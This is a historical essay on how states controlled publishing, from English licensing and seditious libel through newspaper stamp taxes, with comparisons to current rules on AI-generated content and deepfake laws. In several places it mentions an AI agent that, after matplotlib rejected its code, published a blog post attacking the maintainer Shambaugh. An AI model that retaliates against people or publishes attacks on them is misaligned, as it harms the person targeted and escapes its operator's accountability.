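Milton's pamphlet had little to do with the end of licensing. When the Act came up for renewal in the winter of 1694–95, a committee recommended keeping it, but the Commons rejected this without a formal vote. The Lords restored the Act. On 17 April 1695 Edward Clarke, the member for Taunton, presented eighteen reasons for refusing to renew it, recorded in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*. The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired in May.

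Thirteen of the eighteen reasons concern patents, fees, imports and the daily business of the trade. Books could enter England only through London. A customs officer who opened a packet of books without a Stationer and a learned man present would lose his job, although he couldn't know that it held books until he opened it. There was no deadline for inspecting a cargo, so an importer could go bankrupt or his books could get wet and rot while he waited. The Stationers held a monopoly on most of the classical authors, and scholars paid high prices for bad editions. No rule set the licenser's fee, and the Commons said this had led to "great Oppression". They also objected that John Streater had a personal exemption to print whatever he pleased.

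A few of the Commons' reasons did concern liberty. The Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word, and the Commons pointed out that if James II, the Catholic king who lost his throne in 1688, had still been reigning, the ban would have covered books against Catholicism. They also objected to searches of private houses by day or night, and to penalties that judges could set as they liked.

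Clarke was a close friend of the philosopher John Locke, who had been sending him complaints about the Act. According to Deazley, Locke mentioned the liberty to print but directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". Deazley agrees with the historian J. P. Kenyon that the Company's hold on the trade influenced the Commons more than any abstract love of freedom did.

The Commons' first reason for giving up licensing was that the Act had failed in its purpose. It set no penalty for seditious books, whose authors were already liable under the common law, but it punished people heavily for matters that concerned neither Church nor state. The Commons kept the option of prosecuting authors for seditious libel.

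Controversial books followed almost at once. Kazan mentions Locke's *The Reasonableness of Christianity* and John Toland's *Christianity Not Mysterious* (1696). Kazan also puts later newspaper sales at 44,000 copies a week. By one count, the number of printing houses in England rose from 20 in 1695 to 103 in 1724. The 1695 figure matches the old legal quota, so it may leave out printers who were already working illegally. *When the Law Advances Access to Learning (2017)* describes a wave of piracy and sedition that lasted until the copyright statute of 1710.

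The growth can't all be credited to the end of censorship, because the same Act had also limited the number of printers and protected the Stationers' monopolies, and those controls ended at the same time. There was also no repeat of the sudden surge of the early 1640s.

Licensing therefore does badly on most of the four tests. Printers evaded it, it suppressed lawful news, and it lasted only while a government kept renewing it. It is unclear whether it reduced real harm, because nobody counted damaging lies and officials were mostly not looking for them.

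### What the Catholic Index cost

Milton drew evidence from his travels in Italy, where controls were stricter than in England. He met Galileo there, by then a prisoner of the Inquisition, and heard scholars complain that censorship had left them writing nothing but flattery and bombast. Economists have since tried to measure whether censorship has that effect.

Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* distinguishes two ways the Catholic Church controlled books: examining them before printing and prohibiting them afterwards. The *Index of Prohibited Books* was a form of the second, listing works that Catholics must not print or read, but it operated alongside the advance approvals that Milton mocked. According to Bridwell Library's *Index Librorum Prohibitorum*, the first edition to come out of the Council of Trent, in 1564, banned without explanation everything by 610 authors, particular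 works by 69 more and 297 anonymous titles.

In *Freedom of the Press?*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert digitised the lists of censored books, with their authors, printers and places of publication, and sorted them by subject and language. This let them compare what printers produced before and after the Church banned an author. They found that printing of forbidden authors fell, as the Church intended, but that knowledge also spread less widely and cities grew more slowly. In a short account of the work, the CAGE Research Centre (2022), an economics institute at the University of Warwick, adds that creative people moved from places that censored the press to places that resisted.

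The economists Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix studied members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. Judged by their publications, censored authors were at first better than uncensored ones, but the gap narrowed over time. Scholars choosing a subject could see which kinds of work got people into trouble. Blasutto and de la Croix modelled that choice and estimated that censorship cut publications per scholar by 30 per cent on a logarithmic scale, which is not the same as 30 per cent fewer books. Half of the loss came from banned books being harder to find, and half from talented people moving into safe subjects.

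This second half is the kind of loss described in the third test, books that nobody dared to write. It can be measured here only because the model estimates what scholars would otherwise have done, so the 30 per cent figure depends on the model's accuracy. Italy also suffered plague and lost trade in this period, and no statistical method can completely remove those influences. Still, the narrowing gap in quality is hard to explain if censorship had no effect on what people chose to write.

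The Index seems to have suppressed the works it targeted more reliably than English licensing did. One likely reason is that its enforcers believed in it, whereas the Stationers had a business to run. It was also a list of names, which a printer could check in a minute without anyone reading a manuscript. That made it easy to enforce but crude, since a banned author's harmless books were banned too.

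### One venue's rule for its own pages

Many websites now accept AI text only if a person has approved it. Such a rule resembles licensing but covers much less. After 1662, no press in England could lawfully print a book that the licenser had refused. When matplotlib's maintainers reject an agent's code, the operator can still publish it elsewhere. Because other venues remain open, a refusal by one deprives the public of little, but it also can't stop a harmful text from appearing.

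The difference shrinks when one venue dominates. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, usually before any journal has reviewed them. A mathematician whose paper arXiv rejects can put it on a personal page, but far fewer colleagues will see it there. arXiv's rules on AI text are still far from a state licence, because nobody goes to prison for ignoring them, but its refusals matter more than a small software project's.

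Some venues leave the reading to the person submitting the work. Matplotlib's human-in-the-loop rule does this for code, and Wikipedia has moved in the same direction. In August 2025 its English-language editors agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it was plainly machine-written and nobody had reviewed it. The signs they look for include phrases addressed to the chatbot's user and references to works that don't exist. In March 2026 the editors barred the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions such as light copy-editing. Looking for such phrases and references catches careless people. An editor who checks the references and deletes the chatbot's phrases will usually get through, though by then a human has at least read the text.

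arXiv has partly relied on other people's reviewers. Since October 2025 its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only if a journal or conference has already accepted them, because AI had made such papers quick to write. This relieves arXiv's volunteer moderators and sends the reading to journals, which have a shortage of reviewers too. In January 2026 arXiv also tightened the rules for newcomers, so that a university email address alone no longer qualifies someone to post. That rule vets the person instead of the text, much as Star Chamber's list of twenty printers did, and it has the same weakness, that a newcomer with good work and no contacts has to find someone to vouch for them.

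All these rules respond to the same limit on reviewing time. If reviewers have a fixed number of hours a week and submissions triple, each manuscript gets a third of the time it had before, unless someone recruits more reviewers.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) report in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* that arXiv received 181,595 submissions between January and August 2025 and 230,322 in the same months of 2026. That gives a realistic value for k of about 1.27, so with the same moderators each paper would get 79 per cent of the attention it got a year earlier. The mathematics listing, which includes papers cross-listed from other fields, grew from 35,307 entries to 47,127, so the share there falls to 75 per cent. arXiv may have added moderators between the two years, in which case both shares are higher.

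AI probably explains part of the rise. Nee and colleagues estimated how mathematics would have grown if it had followed a weighted mix of other fields, and the actual total was 11.9 per cent higher. Other versions of the comparison gave 9.6 to 14.9 per cent. The gap doesn't measure AI's total effect, because researchers in the other fields use AI too, and it could also reflect something particular to mathematics. The change in individual output is more suggestive. The proportion of authors with at least five submissions in the eight months rose from 2.45 to 3.80 per cent, and the proportion with at least ten more than doubled, from 0.21 to 0.49 per cent.

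Reviewers can save time for the promising manuscripts by glancing at everything and reading only those in full. But if a glance takes a fraction f of the time of a full review, glancing at k times as many manuscripts as before uses kf of the reviewers' total time. With three times the manuscripts and a glance that takes a tenth as long as a full review, 30 per cent of the time is gone, and the reviewers can fully read only 70 papers for every 100 they read before. With ten times the manuscripts, glancing takes all their time.

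Triage is still worthwhile if a quick look picks out the good papers, but AI makes that harder. Reviewers used to learn a good deal from clumsy prose or missing references, and a model can now produce fluent prose and a plausible bibliography in seconds. Software can do some of this screening, but its mistakes then affect which authors get a human reader at all. Otherwise, a venue has to reduce k by limiting how much each person may submit or charging them to submit.

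## Did prosecuting criticism of the government work?

When the Commons gave up licensing in 1695, members knew that ministers could still prosecute authors and printers for seditious libel. Prosecution was more practical than licensing as the press grew, because officials had to read only the texts that had already caused trouble. Milton had also accepted this kind of control, since it came after publication.

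### Coke's rules

English judges worked out the doctrine in Star Chamber. In 1605 a man known in the report only as L. P. confessed to writing verses that mocked a dead Archbishop of Canterbury and his successor. Edward Coke, who had prosecuted the case as Attorney General, recorded the court's decision in *The Case de Libellis Famosis*. A libel on a private person was criminal because it might provoke his relatives to bloody revenge. A libel on a magistrate was worse because it also brought scandal on the government, and Coke thought no scandal was greater than the idea that the king had appointed corrupt men. Libelling a dead magistrate was still a crime, since the government "dieth not".

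Truth was no defence either. Coke reasoned that in a settled country anyone with a grievance should take it to the courts instead of avenging himself in writing. Egan also cites an argument by William Hudson, the barrister who wrote the leading treatise on Star Chamber, that a true libel was more likely than a false one to start a fight. This makes sense if the crime is disturbing the peace, because a bishop who does take bribes may be angrier at being accused of it than an innocent one. But the rule protected officials most when they had done wrong, and it sent their critics to complain to courts that the same government ran.

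Anonymity made the offence more serious. Coke compared the libeller to a poisoner, because a man facing a sword knows his enemy and can defend himself, but nobody can guard against poison. Since anonymous libellers were so hard to find, he wanted those who were caught to be punished severely. The penalties were a fine or prison and, in extreme cases, the pillory and the loss of the offender's ears. Anyone who found a libel on a private person could burn it, but a libel on an official had to go straight to a magistrate, who would try to trace the author. The comparison with poison fits the matplotlib case rather well, since Shambaugh could reply to the agent's post but couldn't find the person behind the agent.

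The rule about juries came later. Coke had no need to discuss juries because Star Chamber sat without them. After Parliament abolished the court, libel cases went to the ordinary criminal courts, where judges kept control by limiting what juries decided. Jurors decided whether the accused had written or published the text and whether it referred to the people the prosecutor said it did, while the judges decided whether it was a libel. In one trial in *Records of Judicial Cases (1670-88)*, the judge tells the jury that the question is whether the accused was the author or publisher, and that they may presume this from the circumstances, as juries did even in capital cases.

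Judges defended this division by saying that lawyers should decide the legal meaning of a document, as they did for deeds and contracts. They argued that if juries decided it, the law would vary from one jury to the next. In practice, a juror who thought the words true and harmless still had to help convict the printer.

### Juries that refused

Opponents of New York's governor, William Cosby, started the *New-York Weekly Journal* in 1733 to attack him, and John Peter Zenger printed it. Two grand juries declined to indict Zenger. In November 1734 the governor's council had him arrested anyway, and the attorney general charged him by information, a procedure that bypassed the grand jury. Zenger couldn't raise the bail and spent more than eight months in jail while his wife, Anna, kept the paper going.

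At the trial in August 1735, Zenger's lawyer, Andrew Hamilton, admitted that his client had printed the papers, which under the usual rule should have ended the case. Hamilton argued that words had to be false to be libellous and offered to prove that these were true. When Chief Justice James DeLancey refused to hear the evidence, Hamilton told the jurors that they could judge the law as well as the facts. They acquitted Zenger within minutes.

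A jury's verdict binds no later court, so the trial did not make truth a defence in American law, though popular accounts often say it did. It did change what a prosecutor could expect from a colonial jury, and royal governors seldom prosecuted their critics again. The colonies' elected assemblies could jail people for contempt without a jury, and they went on doing so. New York's assembly jailed the merchant Alexander McDougall in the winter of 1770–71 over a broadside attacking it. This contrast suggests that the governors held back more because of juries than because of any new tolerance of criticism.

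In London, the way the government searched for an author backfired. On 23 April 1763, issue 45 of *The North Briton*, a weekly run by the MP John Wilkes, attacked the speech in which George III had praised the peace with France. The paper was unsigned, so Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, issued a general warrant ordering his messengers to seize its authors, printers and publishers, none of whom it named. They arrested 49 people, including Wilkes.

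Many of the 49 sued. William Huckle, a journeyman printer, had spent about six hours in custody, where the messenger gave him beefsteak and beer. A jury awarded him £300, about five and a half years' pay at his wage of a guinea a week. Wilkes won £1,000 from the under-secretary who had supervised the search of his house and, in 1769, £4,000 from Halifax himself. Judges ruled against general warrants, and the Commons condemned them in 1766.

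In 1764 a jury convicted Wilkes of libel for reprinting No. 45, but by then he was in France. He came back in 1768 and won a seat in Parliament for Middlesex before the court sent him to prison for 22 months. Soldiers fired on a crowd outside the prison and killed several people. The Commons expelled him, and the Middlesex voters elected him again three times. By 1774 he was Lord Mayor of London and back in Parliament. The prosecution had made No. 45 famous for a decade, and his supporters chalked the number on doors all over the city.

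Ministers did no better against a writer they never identified. From January 1769 the *Public Advertiser*, a London daily, printed a series of savage letters attacking the government, signed "Junius". One published that December addressed the king directly. The attorney general couldn't charge Junius, so he charged the newspaper's printer, Henry Sampson Woodfall, and several people who had reprinted or sold the letter. One jury convicted the bookseller John Almon. Woodfall's jury found him "guilty of printing and publishing only", a verdict that avoided calling the letter a libel. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, ordered a new trial, which collapsed because the prosecution couldn't produce the original newspaper. Another jury acquitted the printer John Miller.

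Junius went on writing until January 1772. Most historians think he was Philip Francis, a clerk in the War Office, but nobody has proved it. Because Junius stayed hidden, Coke's severity towards anonymous authors had no effect on him, and the government punished the people in the publishing trade whom it could find.

The argument over juries peaked in 1784 with the trial of William Shipley, the Dean of St Asaph, for republishing his brother-in-law's pamphlet in favour of parliamentary reform. His jury too found him guilty of publishing only. His lawyer, Thomas Erskine, argued that jurors must decide whether a text was criminal. Mansfield upheld the old rule, but the court then freed Shipley because the words in the charge did not amount to a crime. Parliament adopted Erskine's position in Fox's Libel Act of 1792, named after the opposition leader Charles James Fox. The Act let jurors give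 a verdict on the whole case and barred judges from telling them to convict merely because the accused had published the text. Truth was not a defence to criminal libel in England until 1843.

### What a trial cost the government

A prosecutor had to repeat the libel in open court, where reporters could copy it down and reprint it. Zenger's backers published an account of his trial that went through many editions. A prosecution also gave the defendant a public platform and a sympathetic story, and people who had never read the text bought it out of curiosity.

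William Hone's trials in December 1817 combined all these drawbacks. Hone had published parodies of the Church of England's catechism, litany and creed that mocked government ministers. The attorney general charged him with blasphemous libel, a related offence, in three trials on successive days. Hone defended himself by reading out older parodies that nobody had prosecuted, including one by a member of the current cabinet, and the courtroom laughed. All three juries acquitted him. He then published reports of the trials, and public donations to him came to about £3,000.

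Prosecution worked better than the famous acquittals suggest. Zenger was acquitted, but only after the governor had kept him in jail for most of a year. An attorney general could file charges and leave them pending for years without a trial while the printer paid lawyers. Most printers also lacked the crowds that supported Wilkes. The threat of prosecution probably stopped more writing than convictions did, though nobody can count the pamphlets that printers turned down.

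Ministers also had real dangers in mind. A Jacobite army, fighting to put the family of James II back on the throne, had marched as far south as Derby in 1745. By the end of 1792 France had abolished its monarchy and was offering help to any people that wanted to do the same. That December the government tried Thomas Paine, who was safely in France, for the second part of *Rights of Man*, which called for an end to hereditary rule. Attorney General Archibald Macdonald told the jury that he had let the expensive first part pass because its readers could judge it for themselves. He said he prosecuted the second because cheap copies were reaching everyone, even children, whose sweets came wrapped in its pages. Fox's Act had given jurors the power to decide whether a publication was libellous six months earlier, but this jury convicted Paine without leaving the courtroom.

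Macdonald objected to the fall in the price of publishing as much as to the argument. His prosecution also shows that jury trial gave critics only limited protection. Jurors protected critics whose opinion of the government they shared, as in Middlesex, but gave little protection when they were frightened.

It is hard to say whether the convictions of the 1790s reduced radical writing. Courts jailed several booksellers for selling Paine's work, and radical publishing had shrunk sharply by 1800. By then Parliament had also banned the main reform societies, restricted public meetings and required printers to register their presses. Those measures probably did more to suppress it, because they didn't depend on persuading a jury each time.

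### The Sedition Act of 1798

The United States adopted a reformed version of the crime in July 1798, when President John Adams signed the Sedition Act. It punished false, scandalous and malicious writing against the government, Congress or the president with up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $2,000. The accused could offer truth as a defense, the jury decided the law as well as the facts, and the prosecutor had to prove bad intent. Hamilton had asked the court for most of this in Zenger's case. The Act is therefore a test of whether the old rules on truth and juries had made prosecution unjust.

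Adams's party, the Federalists, had reasons for alarm. French ships had seized hundreds of American merchant vessels, and French officials had demanded a bribe before they would negotiate. In 1796 the French envoy had openly campaigned for Adams's rival, Thomas Jefferson, whose supporters called themselves Republicans. Benjamin Franklin Bache edited the leading Republican newspaper, the Philadelphia *Aurora*. When he printed a letter from the French foreign minister before the president had sent it to Congress, Federalists concluded, but never proved, that France was paying him. A description of Wendell Bird's book on the prosecutions quotes their fear of "domestic treachery" (Legal History Blog, *Bird, "Criminal Dissent"*, 2020).

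The Federalists also had a theory of politics that made criticism illegitimate. They believed the people had their say at elections and should otherwise keep their criticism to themselves, according to Reason's *Criminal Dissent* (2020), a review of the same book. Justice William Paterson told a Vermont grand jury in October 1798 that no government could last if such offenders could "spread their poison with impunity", a comparison Coke had made nearly two centuries earlier (Bird, *New Light on the Sedition Act of 1798*, 2016).

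The truth defence hardly helped anyone. Most of the statements on trial were opinions or insults, which nobody can prove. Matthew Lyon, a Vermont congressman, had accused Adams of a thirst for "ridiculous pomp". At his trial he asked Paterson, the presiding judge, whether he had seen this pomp when he dined with the president. Paterson said he had seen only plainness, and the jury convicted Lyon. In 1800 Justice Samuel Chase told the jury trying the writer Thomas Cooper that the accused must prove every one of his charges "to the marrow". At the trial of the pamphleteer James Callender, Chase refused to hear a witness who could support only part of a sentence. Federalists also held most of the important offices in these trials, including those of the prosecutors, the judges and the marshals who summoned the jurors.

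The Act protected the president and Congress but not the vice-president, who was Jefferson. It also expired on 3 March 1801, the last full day of Adams's term, so no later government could use it against the Federalists.

### How many people did the government prosecute?

The usual count, from a 1956 study by James Morton Smith, is fourteen indictments under the Act plus three cases under the common law. Earlier and later historians gave figures between fourteen and seventeen. Bird's notes show that some left out the common-law cases, while others reached fourteen by including them and counting pairs of defendants as single cases.

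Bird returned to the court files and to the papers of Timothy Pickering, the secretary of state who ran the enforcement, which are all handwritten and fill 69 rolls of microfilm. Keyser (2020), in *Prosecuting the Sedition Act, 1*, reprints Bird's explanation of what earlier historians had missed, including eighteen of Pickering's letters about further cases, failed indictments and orders to prosecute. In a 2016 book, Bird added 22 prosecutions to the usual fourteen, for a total of 36, according to Legal History Blog (2016). By 2020 the total had reached 51 prosecutions and 126 defendants, which Schafer compares with the usual fourteen in *First Amendment News 277*.

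Much of the increase comes from prosecutions after a tax revolt. In March 1799 an armed crowd led by John Fries freed prisoners whom a federal marshal had arrested in eastern Pennsylvania for resisting a new tax on houses. Prosecutors charged the leaders with treason and many others under the Sedition Act. Only four of those Sedition Act cases concerned speech or writing. The rest came under the Act's first section, which covered conspiracies to oppose the government's measures.

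So the larger figure is the better measure of how heavily the government used the Act, but it overstates how many people were prosecuted for criticism, because it includes people who helped to free prisoners by force, which any government would punish. The older count is too low even as a count of critics. Bird's additions include two Vermont printers, Judah and Alden Spooner, and Alden was charged with printing a letter by Lyon. People at the time already knew of more cases than later historians did. A newspaper report from the autumn of 1799 put the number at 22, before the last round of prosecutions had begun.

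Counts of prosecutions leave out other forms of pressure on critics. John Ogden, a clergyman, carried a petition to Adams on Lyon's behalf and wrote for the *Aurora* against political persecution. In February 1799 he went to jail in Connecticut over a debt from 1785 that he owed to Oliver Wolcott, the secretary of the Treasury. Wolcott's brother, who handled the matter, later decided that Ogden would never pay and that keeping him in jail wasn't worth the cost.

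### Did the Act silence anyone?

Nine of the fourteen recognised cases were against editors, newspaper owners or political writers. The others included a state legislator who had collected signatures against the Act and two drinkers in Newark. Law Gazette's *Criminal Dissent* reports that when the two men heard a cannon salute for Adams, they said they didn't care if it went through his backside. The tavern owner had them arrested, and they paid $200 in fines between them.

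Ten of the fourteen cases ended in a conviction or a guilty plea. In the other four, one editor died before trial, another evaded it, and the government or the courts dropped the remaining two. Prosecutions under the Act succeeded in court far more often than those of the Junius printers had.

Prosecution also closed some newspapers. William Durrell's small paper at Mount Pleasant, New York, closed after his arrest under the Act. The New York *Time Piece* stopped publishing in the summer of 1798, after the government arrested its editors on common-law charges shortly before the Act took effect. One of them agreed to leave the country to avoid a trial. Bache, who also faced a common-law charge, died of yellow fever while awaiting trial, but his successor, William Duane, kept the *Aurora* going through four prosecutions of his own. Printers started new Republican papers faster than the government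 could close old ones. Lyon won re-election from his jail cell, and Jefferson won the presidency in 1800.

According to the publisher's description of Bird's book, the prosecutions contributed to the Federalists' collapse. That seems fair as long as "contributed" isn't taken to mean "caused". The Federalists had also raised taxes to pay for an army that many voters disliked, and Adams and Alexander Hamilton, the party's other leader, had fallen out in public. Still, the Act failed in its political aim, since the party it targeted took over the government.

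The Sedition Act's opponents also won the argument about principle, though historians still dispute how early they held their views. The English jurist William Blackstone had defined a free press as one without "previous restraints", which left the government free to punish publishers afterwards. The historian Leonard Levy argued that most of the founding generation understood the First Amendment in this narrow way, and that Republicans adopted a broader view only when the prosecutions began. Bird disagrees and, according to Schafer, found defendants who had held the broader view years earlier. Thomas Adams, a Boston editor, wrote in the 1780s that newspapers "should never be punished" in matters of politics. Bird also finds that the early Supreme Court justices were almost evenly divided on whether the Act was constitutional. The Court never ruled on it, but in *New York Times v. Sullivan*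 (1964) the justices treated it as condemned by history.

### Laws on AI-made political content

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", released a video, labelled a parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded that manipulating a voice this way "should be illegal" (Spoto 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). On 17 September Newsom signed two bills on deepfakes, meaning fabricated audio or video that passes for a real recording. Lawyers from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute sued on Kohls's behalf within minutes, according to the institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

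AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content and to give users a way to report it. AB 2839 let people sue those who posted or reposted it. AB 2839 covered digitally made or altered audio and video that would seem authentic to a reasonable person, showed candidates or officials doing or saying things they hadn't, and was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fake depictions of ballots and voting machines that could falsely undermine confidence in an election result. The law allowed parody only if it was labeled.

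Judge John A. Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024. He wrote that civil penalties for criticising the government "have no place in our system of governance", as quoted in The Post Millennial's *Judge blocks Gavin Newsom's AI censorship bill as violation of First Amendment*. He struck down AB 2655 from the bench on 5 August 2025, according to the *Kohls v. Bonta* docket published by Pollard (2025). The order, quoted in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, rests on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. It names only X and the video site Rumble, though the reasoning would cover any platform, and it leaves the free-speech claims undecided.

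Mendez issued his final ruling on AB 2839 on 29 August 2025, in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing the robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary in which a fake Joe Biden told people not to vote. But he found that the law punished only fakes that hurt a candidate or weakened confidence in an election, not flattering ones. It didn't require proof that anyone had suffered harm, and it let any recipient sue, even over a repost. He also held that the law was too vague and that the labels it required would "kill the joke".

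California appealed on 19 September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026. The Institute's page lists no decision. Its summary of Kohls's arguments covers only AB 2655, so the ruling against AB 2839 may already be final.

| | Star Chamber rule, 1605 | Sedition Act, 1798 | California's AB 2839, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | Criminal | Lawful if the accused could prove them | Outside the law |
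| Whom it protected | Anyone, and officials above all | President, Congress and government, but not the vice-president | Candidates, officials and the voting process |
| Harm required | None beyond a likely breach of the peace | None beyond a bad intention | Reasonably likely harm |
| Who could bring a case | The Crown | The federal government | Officials, candidates or anyone who received the content |
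| Penalty | Fine, prison, pillory, loss of ears | Fine and prison | Damages and court orders |

The plaintiffs told Mendez that California was repeating the Federalists' mistake. The comparison is unfair on the question of truth. Lyon could not prove that Adams loved pomp, but a court can establish whether Harris ever spoke the words in a recording. This removes the worst problem that defendants faced in the 1798 trials. AB 2839 also carried no risk of prison.

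The one-sidedness is much closer to the old fault. The law banned only hostile fakes, though a fake recording that makes a candidate sound wiser than she is also deceives voters. Like the omission of the vice-president in 1798, this makes the law look as if it protects politicians more than voters. Letting any recipient sue was arguably worse than the older arrangement, because a partisan with a lawyer has little to lose, whereas an attorney general who brought a foolish case could expect to suffer politically, as the Wilkes and Hone cases showed.

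Other states have made the same mistake, including Montana, which required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content. In September 2026, a federal judge found the law likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The judge, Susan Watters, ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). Manney, a critic of the law, attributes its defeat to viewpoint discrimination (*Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, 2026). There are no federal rules on AI in elections, and the state laws follow no common pattern, according to Shapanka (*What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*).

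Mendez sketched laws that might survive. A state could punish false statements about when, where or how to vote, or false speech that actually intimidates or obstructs voters. It could let only candidates sue, and only over real harm to themselves. He also suggested fact-checking and public education, and he was unimpressed by California's expert evidence that fakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up. That evidence deserved more weight. As a small example, some readers saw the agent's attack on Shambaugh but never saw the reply.

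Even under a narrow law, prosecutors have to convince a jury. New Hampshire charged Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the fake Biden calls, with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. Federal regulators had already fined him $6 million, which did not require a jury.

Deepfake laws of this kind would also not have covered the best-known attack by a self-publishing agent, MJ Rathbun's blog post about Shambaugh. AB 2839 applied only to audio and visual media. Even if Shambaugh had been running for office, he would have had to rely on ordinary defamation law and would still have had to find the agent's operator.

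## Did making publishing expensive again work?

From 1712, seventeen years after licensing lapsed, until 1855, Parliament charged newspaper printers for an official stamp on each copy. The tax did not require someone to read every manuscript, as licensing had, or a jury willing to convict, as seditious libel did. Opponents came to call the stamp, along with duties on paper and advertisements, the "taxes on knowledge".

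The first rates were a halfpenny for a paper of half a sheet and a penny for anything up to a full sheet. (Twelve pence, written 12d, made a shilling, and twenty shillings made a pound.) According to *Newspapers*, in the 1860 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica, some MPs had been looking for "a more effectual way for suppressing libels". Oats and Sadler (2007), in *The abolition of taxes on knowledge*, argue that throughout the eighteenth century ministers mainly wanted revenue, and that censorship was a secondary but intended effect.

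Grub Street, London's quarter of hack writers, survived, although Jonathan Swift wrote that summer that it was "dead and gone". Newspaper sales in England rose from about 7.4 million copies a year in the early 1750s to 11.3 million in 1767. Printers also found gaps in the law. The stamp applied only to papers of up to one sheet, so the *Leeds Mercury* came out at a sheet and a half, folded into twelve small pages, and paid nothing.

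Parliament closed that gap and raised the rate in steps to 4d in 1815. When the 1797 increase pushed the price of the *Leeds Mercury* from 4d to 6d, its circulation fell from 3,000 to 800. The tax may not explain the whole fall, because a new owner later rebuilt the paper while the tax was still rising.

### The price of one newspaper

After 1815 a London daily cost 7d. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, one MP calculated that the stamp, the paper duty, printing and the news agents took 5½d of that. The stamp was nominally 4d, but printers got a 20 per cent discount, so it took 3.2d. *The English Common Reader* (Altick, 1957) puts the news vendor's share at a quarter of the cover price. If that share applied here, the news agents took 1.75d, leaving 0.55d for the paper duty and printing.

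| Where the 7d went | Pence |
|---|---|
| Stamp, after the discount | 3.2 |
| News vendor | 1.75 |
| Printing and paper duty | 0.55 |
| Everything else, including reporters, foreign news and profit | 1.5 |

The stamp cost a publisher 3.2d a copy, but he had to add about 4.3d to the price to recover it, because the vendor kept a quarter of what the reader paid. Without the stamp, a 7d paper could have sold for about 2¾d. A labourer earning 16 shillings a week would have spent more than a fifth of his wages on a daily paper at 7d, and about a twelfth at 2¾d.

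Most readers therefore shared newspapers. Altick describes London newsmen who illegally lent out *The Times* seventy or eighty times a day at a penny an hour, then posted the used copies to subscribers in the country. Coffee-houses also took in papers for their customers. One opponent of cutting the duty, recorded in Hansard's *Stamp Duty on Newspapers*, had sent someone to a coffee-shop, where 1½d bought a good cup of coffee and a look at every London newspaper. Coffee-shops did help poor readers, as he suggested, but not people who lacked the money to publish. The MP who broke down the 7d price estimated that starting a morning paper took £30,000 to £40,000, partly because of the taxes.

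### Twopenny papers and the 1819 bonds

The stamp covered news but not opinion, so in November 1816 the radical journalist William Cobbett cut the news from his weekly *Political Register* and printed his commentary as a twopenny pamphlet. The *Register* had cost a shilling and a halfpenny and sold between one and two thousand copies. Within months the pamphlet was selling 40,000 or 50,000.

The UK Parliament ended the exemption of cheap periodicals from stamp duty in December 1819, four months after cavalry attacked a reform meeting in Manchester and killed several people. In the preamble to its *Newspaper and Stamp Duties Act*, it complained of seditious papers sold "at very small Prices". The Act extended the 4d duty to any periodical with news or comment that cost less than 6d, ran to two sheets or fewer and appeared more than once every 26 days. Anyone who published or sold one without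 a stamp faced a £20 penalty.

Parliament exempted papers of "devotion, piety, or charity" from the stamp duty, and Cobbett later titled a new series of radical pamphlets "Monthly Religious Tracts". It also exempted cheap instalments of works already published as books, after London booksellers petitioned to protect their reprints of standard works (Hansard's *Petition Of The Booksellers Against The Newspaper Stamp Duties Bill*). This second exemption covered the works of Thomas Paine, the sort of writing ministers wanted to stop, though it mainly benefited publishers of Gothic horror.

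Publishers also had to give a bond, a pledge of money they would lose if convicted of libel. The Peel Web's *The campaign for a free Press* gives the sums as £300 in London and £200 elsewhere. Ministers had first proposed £500. The bill's sponsor told the Commons that people who ran the press should be "men of some respectability and property" (Hansard). In the Lords, another supporter said the target was publishers who had neither (Hansard).

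A bond is better than a tax in one respect, because an honest publisher never forfeits it and so, in principle, the cost falls on libels instead of on every copy. But the publisher had to find the money, or friends who would guarantee it, before printing anything. For the labourer on 16 shillings a week, £300 was more than seven years' pay.

The cheap radical weeklies either closed or raised their price to 6d and lost readers. Radical opinion then moved to the Sunday newspapers, which paid the stamp duty and mixed politics with crime and scandal. Altick reports that by the end of the 1820s the radical Sunday papers were outselling the conservative ones by almost ten to one.

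### The war of the unstamped

From 1830 some printers ignored the law. The Peel Web's *The Unstamped Press* counts more than 550 illegal journals between then and 1836, mostly selling for 1d to 3d. The best known was the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a penny weekly that the radical printer Henry Hetherington started in 1831, openly defying the stamp.

Only stamped papers could go by post, so publishers of unstamped papers built their own delivery networks. These worked well in London and the factory towns but hardly reached the countryside. Manchester and its surroundings took about a tenth of all the copies. Hetherington once sent porters into the street with bundles of waste paper for the police to seize, while the real copies left by the back door and over the rooftops.

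Street sellers took most of the punishment. Altick counts more than 800 arrests in three and a half years, with 500 people fined, jailed or both. Britannica gives over 700 prosecutions and nearly 500 imprisonments. The Peel Web gives almost 800 imprisonments over a longer period, but that figure may include people who were only arrested. Sentences ran from seven days to three months.

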